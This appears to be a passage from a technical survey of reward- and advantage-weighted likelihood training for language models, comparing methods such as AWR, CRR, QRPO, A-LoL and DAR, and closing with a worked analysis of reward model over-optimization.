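Clipping also makes the baseline matter for a single prompt. Without a cap, subtracting the baseline only multiplies all the weights by a constant. The advantage of d is 2.9, and exp(2.9) is 18.2, which is below the cap, so the same cap changes none of the weights when they are computed from advantages instead of rewards.

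Peng and colleagues use a cap of 20 with β = 0.05, so every advantage above 0.15 gets the maximum weight and every advantage below −0.15 gets a weight under 0.05. Unless the advantages are very small or the code rescales them first, AWR with these settings acts almost like a filter that keeps only actions with positive advantages. Capped exponential weighting becomes exactly this filter in the limit as β approaches zero. Clipping the importance weights that correct for old data serves a different purpose.

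### Exponential weights or an indicator

Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) tested the filter directly in *Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR). CRR trains a Q network on fixed data and weights each recorded action by exp(A/β) or by an indicator that is 1 if A is positive and 0 otherwise. A is the action's Q value minus the average Q value of several actions sampled from the current policy, so the filter becomes stricter as the policy improves. With few sampled actions, noise can make an action look better than it is, so a stricter version of the indicator compares the action with the best of the samples instead of their average.

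CRR uses a learned Q because weights based on recorded returns favor lucky outcomes, as in Štrupl and colleagues' two-action example. The table gives scores on nine simulated control tasks.

| Task | Imitation | Exponential | Indicator | Stricter indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Finger turn | 261 | 714 | 755 | 833 |
| Walker stand | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
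| Walker walk | 417 | 901 | 936 | 951 |
| Cheetah run | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Fish swim | 466 | 517 | 585 | 596 |
| Insert ball | 385 | 625 | 654 | 636 |
| Insert peg | 324 | 387 | 365 | 328 |
| Humanoid run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Average | 379 | 641 | 656 | 641 |

Both kinds of weight beat imitation on every task, and their averages are close. The plain indicator beat the exponential on six tasks, mostly easier ones. On humanoid run, the exponential was far ahead and the stricter indicator did worse than imitation, perhaps because it discarded too much of the data needed to control a complex body. Much of the benefit therefore comes from dropping or down-weighting bad actions, and the shape of the weight matters on some tasks but not on average.

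Wang and colleagues describe AWAC's formulation as equivalent to CRR with exponential weights, but AWAC has a different purpose, which is to train on fixed data first and then continue with new experience. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that AWR and AWAC clearly outperformed two other offline methods, BEAR and BRAC, when training started on suboptimal data and continued in this way. New experience is added to the old dataset, and no separate model of the policy that produced it is needed.

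Implicit Q-learning (2021), the control method that ILQL adapted to text, also trains its policy with weights exp((Q − V)/β), where V is an upper expectile. In the example, the mean is 1.1 and the 0.9 expectile is 2.39, so using the expectile instead of the mean lowers the largest weight from 18.2 to 5.0 at β = 1. The target for a single prompt stays the same, but the smaller weights are less likely to reach a cap.

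### Normalizing over the dataset, the batch or the prompt

Hu and colleagues subtract the dataset's mean reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the target of exponential weights, but it brings typical weights close to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses β in units of the overall spread, so the same β is easier to reuse with another reward model. However, a single mean can't correct for differences between prompts. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, subtracting each prompt's own mean instead raises the effective fraction from 0.50 to 0.67.

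Another option is to normalize the weights within each batch. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) does this with exp(A) in its version of CRR, for numerical stability. The most important changes in that version were learning two Q functions and normalizing the network's layers. Performance fell by 20.8% without the first change and by 16.5% without the second.

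Dividing each weight by the batch total gives every update the same total weight, but it makes each example's weight depend on the rest of its batch. With one example per batch, the normalized weight is always 1 and training becomes imitation. With random pairs of the four responses at β = 1, normalization lowers the target share of d from 0.67 to 0.18. Every pair gets the same total weight whether or not it contains d, so d can receive at most the full weight of the pairs it appears in. Large batches reduce this distortion because their totals vary less relative to the average.

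Normalizing within a prompt requires several responses to it. Dividing their exponential weights by the group's total gives every prompt equal weight, much as dividing by Z would. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives each prompt its own temperature if the result is then exponentiated. For normally distributed rewards, KL(π\*‖μ) is σ²/(2β²), so dividing by σ moves every prompt's target equally far from μ. This is closer to a KL limit in every state than to AWR's relaxed limit, which applies to the average over states. However, if the rewards for a prompt's responses differ only because of noise in the reward model, the division magnifies that noise to the same scale as a real difference.

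Replacing rewards with ranks removes the reward scale. If the rank is a number from 0 to 1, no weight can exceed exp(1/β) and a single extreme reward can't dominate. But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between rewards. In the example, the share of μ's responses that score no better than a given one is 0.4 for a, 0.7 for b, 0.9 for c and 1.0 for d. The reward gap between c and d is twice the gap between b and c, but the rank gap is half as large.

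### Making the normalizer exact

Matrenok and colleagues point out that the normalizer Z(x), a sum over all possible responses, depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference model:

Z(x) = E[exp(r/β)], with responses sampled from π_ref

One can therefore estimate Z by averaging over n sampled responses, but a few very high rewards usually dominate the average. The variance of the estimate of log Z is roughly (1/f − 1)/n, where f is the effective fraction. For normal rewards with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate needs about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt. The paper gives roughly 10⁴⁰, but e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 10⁴³.

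Weighted likelihood can do without Z, but fitting log-probabilities by squared error can't. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which uses squared error, avoids the noisy estimate by choosing a reward whose distribution is known. The quantile reward R_q is the probability that a response from the reference model scores no higher than the given one. If rewards are continuous, R_q is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so

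Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

This normalizer is the same for every prompt. QRPO then minimizes

L = E[(R_q − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

QRPO first samples between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, scores them, and sets R_q to the share that score no higher than the training response. It then trains on single responses, which may come from any source. The gradient has the form of a weighted likelihood. The weight can be negative and reaches zero when the policy matches its target. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training starts by raising the likelihood only of responses that score in the top 23% of the reference distribution. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the resulting policy as approximately taking the best of 1/β + 1 samples.

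Ranks also help increase the effective sample size. At β = 0.1, exponential weights on a uniform reward have an effective fraction of 0.20. For normal rewards with the same standard deviation (0.29), the fraction would be about 0.0002. But the formula for Z is accurate only when there are many distinct reward values. With the four responses in the example and β = 0.25, the formula gives 13.4, while the true value is 19.7. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value instead.

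They compared QRPO with three methods that use pairs of responses: DPO; REBEL, which fits differences in reward; and SimPO, which resembles DPO but uses length-normalized probabilities. They trained 225 models per method. The chat scores in the table are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat responses. The last row gives pass rates on LeetCode programming problems.

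| Model and training data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 32.7% |

QRPO is best or tied for best in every row, though its lead on Mistral is small or absent. On LeetCode, SFT on correct solutions lowered the starting model's pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%, so using the exact pass rate as a reward helped.

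The chat results are less informative about the exact normalizer. The best results used β = 0.0003, and on Magpie-Air QRPO used a single reference response per prompt, which makes R_q either 0 or 1. At that temperature, the target for log(π/π_ref) is about 8 for a response that beats its reference and −3,325 for one that loses. No useful model could come near the second target, so training mainly lowers the probability of losing responses. Matrenok and colleagues found that such small temperatures improved the model quickly at first but later led to sharp degradation, and they advise against them for models that must handle many kinds of task. They recommend repeated rounds at a higher β. They also found that extra reference responses helped more at higher β.

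### Learning rate and optimizer

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the optimum unchanged, but under plain gradient descent it acts like a learning rate ten times higher. AWR uses gradient descent with momentum, so an action with a weight at the cap of 20 moves the parameters twenty times as far as one with a weight of 1. Changing the temperature β, the cap or the baseline changes the average weight, so comparing two temperatures at one learning rate partly compares two step sizes, unless one rescales the weights to have the same average.

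Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical gradient size. Multiplying all the weights by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the steps, but an occasional large weight still does. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been steady at 1 and one batch produces a gradient of 50. With Adam's usual averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.999, that step is about three times the normal size instead of fifty. The spike also raises the running estimate, which reduces later steps to little more than half their normal size. This reduction takes hundreds of steps to fade.

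Many training runs also clip the norm of each batch's gradient. This prevents a large update, but the example with the largest weight still determines most of the direction, and clipping shrinks every other example's contribution too. Capping individual weights avoids this because it reduces only the largest ones. If the loss has a second term, such as a KL penalty or ordinary SFT on other data, the scale of the weights matters under Adam too, because it sets the balance between the two terms.

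## 2023–2025: Comparisons with filtering, PPO and preference optimization

In the first comparisons on language models, in 2023, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and AWR did worse than simple alternatives, though often at temperatures that weighted the samples almost equally. Methods with sharper selection later came close to DPO or beat it. Most of these studies changed the training data, the tuning or the freshness of the samples along with the loss, so their rankings are weaker evidence about the losses than they seem.

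### Mild weights against filtering and conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used rewards from the start of training instead of only in fine-tuning. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. A classifier or a rule-based checker scored every sentence or line of code. They compared ordinary likelihood training with five other objectives:

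- Filtering drops whole documents with a low average score.
- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, and the user asks for "good" text at generation time.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in low-scoring text.
- RWR weights each sentence or line by exp(r/β).
- AWR also subtracts a value estimate at each token, which comes from an extra output layer on the same network.

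Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also offered the best overall trade-off between avoiding bad text and staying close to the output of GPT-3, a much larger model used as the reference for general ability. Filtering was best or second best at avoiding bad text, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. RWR and AWR were only slightly better than ordinary training at avoiding bad text, and they considerably reduced general ability. They did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where both matched or beat conditional training.

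The temperatures explain much of this. For toxicity, the reward was minus the classifier's probability that a sentence is toxic, so it lay between −1 and 0, and the chosen β was 1 for both RWR and AWR. Under RWR, the most toxic sentence possible therefore has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless one. A perfect fit to these weights would lower the odds of a toxic sentence, given the same preceding text, by at most a factor of 2.7, whereas conditional training lowered average toxicity by a factor of 13. On the other two tasks, RWR used β = 10 and a reward equal to minus the number of problems per character. One style violation in a 40-character line gives a weight of exp(−0.0025) = 0.998, so RWR was almost the same as ordinary training.

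Korbak and colleagues tuned β, choosing the settings with the best results on toxicity or rule-breaking and on closeness to GPT-3. Sharper weights may therefore have reduced ability even more. But their tuning also led to batches of 1,024 for RWR and AWR on the toxicity task, compared with 64 for the other objectives. With the same number of tokens, RWR and AWR got one-sixteenth as many updates, which could explain some of the lost ability.

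Using the rewards only in the last part of training, after ordinary pretraining, worked less well than using them throughout. The paper left reinforcement learning with a KL penalty out of that comparison because its results with that method were not competitive with the supervised methods.

Hu and colleagues found a similar ranking when they fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Their version of conditional training writes the numerical reward into the prompt. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

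| Method | Average rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtered imitation | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human evaluators also ranked conditional training and PPO about equal at the top and RWR last. They ranked filtering above SFT, contrary to GPT-4's average ratings.

Setting β = 5 made the RWR weights almost equal, as they were in the pretraining study, while filtering kept only above-average responses. If the rewards were normally distributed, filtering would raise the mean reward of the training text by 0.80 standard deviations and RWR by only 0.20. The KL divergence from the original data would be 0.69 for filtering and 0.02 for RWR.

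Conditional training is closely related to filtering. Suppose that in the running example "good" means a reward of at least 2. A model that fits the marked data exactly will answer a request for "good" text with c two-thirds of the time and d one-third of the time, which is the filtered target. But it also trains on a and b, so it can learn grammar and facts from them without producing them when asked for "good" text. This is consistent with the pretraining result that filtering reduced ability while conditional training mostly did not, although that study filtered whole documents but marked single sentences.

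A numerical score can select a narrower set of outputs than a binary marker. In the example, requesting a reward of 4 would return only d. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, although most of their training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so they relied on the model to extrapolate.

Hu and colleagues' evaluation probably favored long answers. The human judges considered richness of content, clarity and friendly tone, but did not check whether the answers were true. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the RWR model answered only "Technological progress", while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and a conclusion. The gap in compute used is also partly due to software, since Hu and colleagues had not fully optimized their PPO system.

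### Squared error in place of weighted likelihood

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* tested AWR in PPO's usual setting, where the current model generates fresh samples in every round. AWR's target is the latest policy multiplied by exp(A/β), so each round adds another exponential factor. The policy keeps moving away from the initial model because the loss has no term to limit this drift. The problem does not arise in a single round on fixed data.

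The paper's alternative, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), keeps the initial model π_init in the target no matter which policy produced the samples. It minimizes

L = E[(log π(a|s) − log π_init(a|s) − A/β)²]

where a is the next token and s is the text before it. A gradient step on this loss is a weighted-likelihood step, up to a factor of 2, with the weight

A/β − log(π/π_init)

At the start, the logarithm is zero and the weight is A/β, as in the policy gradient. As the probability of a token with a positive advantage rises, its weight shrinks, reaching zero when the token's log-probability has risen by A/β. Unlike AWR's weight, this weight can be negative.

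APA's target leaves out the normalizer Z. The paper argues that Z is close to 1 when A/β is small, because the average advantage is zero. With fresh samples from π, leaving out Z does not change the expected gradient at all. Restoring log Z would only add a constant to the weights after a given prefix, which has no effect for the same reason that a baseline has none. After each prefix, the expected gradient is then a constant multiple of the gradient of the KL-penalized advantage. On fixed data the constant does not cancel, so leaving out Z changes what the model learns.

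The main experiments used models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people chose between two assistant responses. APA reached the highest average reward at all three sizes, with three seeds each. PPO's reward began to fall partway through training on the two smaller models, while AWR stayed stable. On questions from StackExchange, however, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AWR was unstable at every setting tried, and on another 7-billion-parameter model AWR's reward fell immediately. Overall, AWR did worse than APA, and its results against PPO were mixed.

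AWR also ran at a different temperature from APA. Its loss exploded at APA's β of 0.1, so the researchers used β = 1, which gives an advantage of 0.5 a weight of 1.6 instead of 148. Peng and colleagues capped the weights in the original AWR to prevent such explosions, but the loss in this comparison has no cap. A capped version at the lower temperature might have done better.

PPO's results depended on its KL penalty, which the software adjusted automatically during training. In a test with one seed on the smallest model, PPO without the penalty reached a higher reward than APA but moved much further from the initial model. With the penalty, its reward dropped once the model had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. The method of adjusting the penalty therefore accounts for at least some of APA's lead.

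A smaller experiment used only fixed data, with the reward model scoring all responses in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. AWR did better than ILQL, the token-level method that adjusts a model's scores during generation. APA did not carry over to this setting. None of the methods helped much after SFT, which the paper attributes to the gap between the data and the current policy's outputs. For APA, the missing normalizer is another possible cause.

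### A-LoL and its positive advantages

Baheti and colleagues designed Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL) for fixed data. It takes their corrected policy gradient for whole responses and uses the advantage over a reference model π_ref in place of the reward. Its update averages

A(x,y) · clip(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), 0.1, 1.9) · ∇ log π(y|x)

over the responses with positive advantages. Training has four steps:

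- Fine-tune a reference model on the dataset, or take an existing one, and freeze it.
- Sample one response from it for each validation prompt, score these responses, and train a small value network to predict the scores.
- Compute the advantage of every training response and discard the negative ones.
- Sample the remaining responses in proportion to their advantages and apply the update.

For the assistant data, the value network trained on only 280 scored responses, which took about ten minutes. With so few examples, it may not learn much about how prompts differ, in which case the advantage is close to the reward minus an overall average.

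In an ablation, discarding responses with negative advantages worked better than keeping them with negative weights. Tests of negative weights on mathematics have had different results.

A-LoL samples responses in proportion to their advantage A and then multiplies the loss by A, so a response's influence grows with A². In the running example, with the importance weight set to 1, weighting the responses with positive advantage by A gives d a target probability of 0.62 and raises the mean reward to 3.23. Weighting them by A² gives 0.84 and 3.68. A-LoL therefore selects much more sharply than the RWR baselines of 2023.

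Baheti and colleagues tried several alternatives to the ratio π/π_ref for the whole response:

| Variant | Change |
|---|---|
| A-LoL (ref. free) | Sets the ratio to 1 |
| A-LoL seq. | Uses a separate clipped ratio for each token |
| A-LoL KL | Replaces the ratio with a penalty on log(π/π_ref) |
| R-LoL | Keeps the ratio but uses the reward instead of the advantage |

Despite its name, "A-LoL seq." is the variant with per-token ratios. A whole-response ratio is the product of many token ratios, so it quickly becomes extreme. Without clipping, the loss soon stopped being a valid number. With clipping, 66% of whole-response ratios were above the upper limit and 23% were below the lower one, so 89% were replaced by one of two constants. Of the per-token ratios, 76% stayed within the limits.

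In the KL variant, π_ref is frozen, so the gradient of log(π/π_ref) is ∇ log π and the update becomes (A − β)∇ log π. The penalty therefore subtracts β from every advantage, and responses with positive advantages smaller than β get negative weights. This would be a real KL penalty if the responses came from π, but on fixed data it can lower their probabilities without limit. Baheti and colleagues found that this variant could become unstable late in training, and on one task its output degenerated.

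### Results on assistant conversations

The main test used LLaMA-7B and 143,000 conversations from the Helpful and Harmless data. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the training rewards, and a larger one scored the responses to 8,200 test prompts. Each method ran with three seeds. The test responses that people had preferred scored 50.3 and averaged 46.7 in length.

| Method | Training responses | Test reward | Average length |
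|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| SFT | Preferred | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 |
| Reward weighting | Preferred | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 |
| A-LoL (ref. free) | Preferred, A > 0 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | Preferred, A > 0 | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL seq. | Preferred, A > 0 | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 |
| A-LoL KL | Preferred, A > 0 | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 |
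| PPO | Its own samples | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 |

Plain SFT on the preferred responses added 7.2 points, more than half of A-LoL's gain over the starting model. Weighting by reward added 2.9, replacing the reward with positive advantages added 1.6, and the importance weight added 0.9.

The weighted methods trained only on preferred responses, so human raters had already done much of the selection. A-LoL still discarded about 46,000 of these responses, or a third. Of the 50 with the lowest advantages, 26 were unsafe and two contained inappropriate opinions. A preferred response only has to be better than one alternative, so an absolute score can catch bad responses that were chosen over other bad ones. The experiment doesn't show how well the weighting would work on the full mixture of preferred and rejected responses.

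PPO is a weak baseline here. Its responses were about a third as long as the preferred ones, and very short answers are usually safe but seldom useful. It scored 64.0 on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, almost level with A-LoL's 64.3, but only 39.7 on one set of requests for help, where A-LoL scored 50.3. Baheti and colleagues tried four learning rates, tuned PPO on one seed and trained it for about six days, compared with about one day for SFT. An outside PPO model they tested gave even shorter answers and scored 37.1. PPO tied for first place in Hu and colleagues' study, so its low score here is more likely due to the setup than to the method.

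DPO had the highest average reward, and its responses were longer and less varied. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses with the preferred test responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Method | Safety, people | Helpfulness, people | Safety, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.5 | 47.8 | 60.2 | 41.2 |
| A-LoL | 46.7 | 53.5 | 68.4 | 53.8 |
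| A-LoL seq. | 63.3 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 54.7 |

The human results can't distinguish the methods, because each safety figure rests on fewer than 50 comparisons and the ten-point gap between DPO and A-LoL seq. is about one standard error. GPT-4's preference for A-LoL on helpfulness is statistically stronger, at about three standard errors. However, GPT-4 was told that a good response has no unimportant or repetitive details, which counts against DPO's longer answers. Length may explain why the reward model and GPT-4 rank the methods differently.

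### Training on downvoted replies

Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on worse data by training a small dialogue model (355 million parameters) on two datasets of Reddit replies, one with 88,000 upvoted replies and the other with 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely popularity and variety of vocabulary.

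| Method | Upvoted data | Downvoted data |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Reward weighting | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| A-LoL (ref. free) | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL seq. | 3.28 | 3.18 |

A-LoL did almost as well when trained on downvoted replies as on upvoted ones. It discarded 48% of the downvoted data and 36% of the upvoted data. This is good evidence that selecting data by advantage works better than weighting it by raw reward, which is nearly constant when scores cluster around 3.

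The result is weaker evidence of robustness to bad data. The two reference models differ by only 0.06 in reward, so the downvoted replies were hardly worse by this measure. The experiment also used the same five scores for training and testing, with no human ratings as a check.

On a third task, predicting the causes and effects of everyday situations, reward weighting raised a classifier's quality score from 84.6 to 88.5. A-LoL without the whole-response importance weight reached 92.2, and full A-LoL reached 92.8, compared with 93.5 for human-written answers. Here too, discarding and weighting by advantage accounted for most of the improvement, and the importance weight added little.

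Weighting by the reward itself can work in other settings. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* applies it to short question-answering conversations with a fixed number of turns, where the model either reasons about possible answers or asks a clarifying question. The paper reports major gains in reward and language quality over methods based on SFT and DPO. The gain in reward is less surprising than the gain in language quality, because the competing methods do not optimize the reward directly.

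### Two KL terms and fresh samples

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, returned to fresh sampling and kept the weighted likelihood. Their method, DAR, addresses AWR's drift with a second KL penalty. For each prompt it maximizes

E_π[A] − α·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_t)

where π_t is the current model, which produces the samples. The first penalty keeps the policy near the initial model and the second limits the size of each step. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation with one KL limit, gives

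π\* = π_ref^(α/(α+β)) · π_t^(β/(α+β)) · exp(A/(α+β)) / Z

This target is a weighted geometric mean of the two models, adjusted by the advantage. Dividing it by π_t and dropping Z gives the weight for each sample:

w = (π_ref/π_t)^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A/(α+β))

The first factor lowers the weight of responses that are already much more likely than under the initial model. When α = 0, this factor equals 1 and DAR becomes AWR.

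This stops the drift because there is a policy that further rounds leave unchanged. Setting π\* equal to π_t and solving gives that policy as π_ref·exp(A/α)/Z, provided that the scale of the advantages stays fixed. So α determines where training ends up, and β only affects how quickly it gets there. When α is zero, repeated exact rounds continue until the policy always picks the best response.

DAR samples several responses per prompt, subtracts their mean reward to get advantages, standardizes these over the batch and caps the combined weight at 20. It then takes one gradient step and samples again. In the ablations on helpfulness, the best value of α + β was 0.05, and win rates were highest when α made up 10% of the sum, the lowest share tested.

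With these settings, DAR is close to filtering. A response one standard deviation above average has an advantage factor of exp(20), or about 485 million, so its weight is capped. The reference factor can bring the weight below the cap only after the response's log-probability has risen by 170, or by 21 if the α share is 80%. He et al. found that higher shares led to shorter responses and lower win rates, as expected from a stronger pull toward the initial model.

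They trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge during training. The table gives the percentage of responses from each method's best checkpoint that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the initial model's. RLOO is REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed human choices | 67.2 ± 1.9 | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 77.9 ± 0.9 |
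| DPO on fresh samples | 78.5 ± 1.5 | 89.8 ± 0.6 | 83.6 ± 0.7 |
| PPO | 65.9 ± 5.2 | 72.9 ± 1.8 | 82.2 ± 0.5 |
| RLOO | 80.2 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.1 |
| SFT on the best of n samples | 98.1 ± 0.5 | 88.3 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 0.5 |
| DAR | 98.3 ± 0.6 | 92.7 ± 1.1 | 85.8 ± 0.4 |

DAR has the highest average on every task. The most similar method in the table is SFT on the best of n samples, which is filtered imitation with fresh data. The two tie on summaries, and DAR leads by 4.4 points on helpfulness and 1.5 on harmlessness.

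Length may have helped DAR and best-of-n on summaries, where they averaged 250 and 409 characters, compared with 162 for RLOO. It can't explain DAR's lead over DPO on helpfulness, because DAR's responses on that task were only about half as long as DPO's.

DPO also had poorer labels. The judge chose between two responses for DPO, but gave each response a score for DAR, RLOO and PPO. The scores agreed with human choices more often than the direct choices did, for example 75.0% versus 71.4% on summaries. Some of DAR's lead over DPO could therefore come from the form of the feedback.

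A harder test started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and used a reward model trained on human preferences. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DAR raised the score from 8.40 to 8.53 ± 0.07. RLOO reached 8.50 ± 0.08 and best-of-n 8.42 ± 0.02, so the difference between DAR and RLOO is well within the noise.

DAR did almost as well with a single sample per prompt, where the per-prompt baseline has no role and the method reduces to weighting by rewards. This suggests that the cap, the standardization and the steady supply of new samples matter more here than an accurate advantage.

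### Seeds, data and tuning

These papers often give stability as a reason to prefer weighted likelihood. In Baheti and colleagues' runs, the standard deviation of test reward across seeds was 0.3 for A-LoL, 0.8 for DPO and 1.4 for DPO without a reference model, and the validation curves showed the same pattern. But three seeds give a very rough estimate of spread. If results are normally distributed, one standard deviation must be about six times another to differ significantly at the 5% level, and DPO's is less than three times A-LoL's.

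The evidence that PPO can be unstable is stronger. On summaries, its spread was more than nine times DAR's. But RLOO, which is also a policy-gradient method, had a smaller spread than DAR on two of the three tasks, so the instability seems to come from PPO's additional parts or their tuning rather than from policy gradients in general. A small spread also does not imply high quality, since PPO had the smallest spread in Baheti and colleagues' study and scored below SFT.

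Sampling new responses during training can change results as much as the choice of loss. DPO gained between 5.6 and 11.3 points when He and colleagues switched it from a fixed dataset to new samples, although the switch also replaced human preference labels with a model's. DAR's results therefore can't show that a weighted loss would beat DPO on a fixed dataset.

The most informative comparisons keep the source of the responses and the scores the same across methods. On the preferred assistant responses, A-LoL without an importance weight beat SFT by 4.5 points and reward weighting by 1.6. With fresh samples, DAR beat best-of-n filtering by 0.2 to 4.4 points. Both results support selecting sharply by relative quality, with the exact shape of the weights adding at most a small further gain.

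Baheti and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every fixed-data method in these comparisons, although the losses differ in scale. Tuning the rate separately for DPO might have reduced its variation across seeds or raised its score.

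## 2022–2026: Exploitation of learned reward models

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments, so some of its scores are wrong. Training a language model too far toward higher scores can make its text worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Weighted training on a fixed dataset offers some protection because it can only favor responses already in the data. However, it gives the most weight to any overrated responses in the data, and exponential weights magnify the errors.

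### Proxy scores and gold scores

Measuring over-optimization requires both the proxy score used in training and a better score that stands in for the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this "gold" standard because human labels were too expensive. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then raised the proxy score using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

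With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π_init), where π_init is the model before optimization, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

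Larger proxies and more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimize more, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though according to the paper this may depend on the training settings.

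The best-of-n result is the most relevant to weighted likelihood because best-of-n returns only responses sampled from the initial model, and fine-tuning on the selected responses is a form of filtered imitation. Sharp selection from a large pool is therefore enough to cause over-optimization, even without a policy that searches for new responses.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. If rewards are normally distributed, exponential weights reach the same divergence at a temperature β of 0.29 standard deviations. At a β of one standard deviation, their divergence is about that of best-of-n with n between 3 and 4. Hu and colleagues' reward-weighted regression used nearly equal weights, so it could hardly have over-optimized.

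*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reuses this design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It varies the noise in the preference labels and increases the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. It also uses best-of-n.

### What a fixed dataset prevents

PPO samples from the model it is training. If the reward model scores a bad sample too highly, the update makes similar samples more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. Weighted likelihood training on a fixed dataset has no such loop, because it never scores or rewards responses outside the dataset.

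The temperature also limits how far the target can move. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the target π\* satisfies

KL(π\*‖μ) ≤ R²/(8β²)

In the running example R is 4, so the limit is 2 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 2. The actual divergences are about half as large.

A small KL divergence limits the damage. If true quality varies over a range B, Pinsker's inequality implies that its average can't change by more than B·√(KL/2), however wrong the reward model is. But this bound limits improvement as much as harm, and it is too loose to be useful at larger divergences.

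### An overrated response in the data

Suppose the rewards in the running example, (0, 1, 2, 4), come from a reward model, and the true qualities are (0, 1, 2, 0). The model scores a, b and c correctly but gives its highest score to d, which is worthless. The table shows the mean reward and mean true quality of the exact target for different weights.

| Weights | Mean reward | True quality | KL(π\*‖μ) |
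|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (imitation) | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| exp(r/β), β = 4 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| exp(r/β), β = 2 | 2.08 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | 3.14 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| exp(r/β), β = 1, capped at 20 | 2.51 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 1 if r ≥ 2, else 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

As β falls, the mean reward keeps rising, while true quality rises slightly and then drops below that of plain imitation. This happens without any search during training, because the weights amplify a mistake already in the data.

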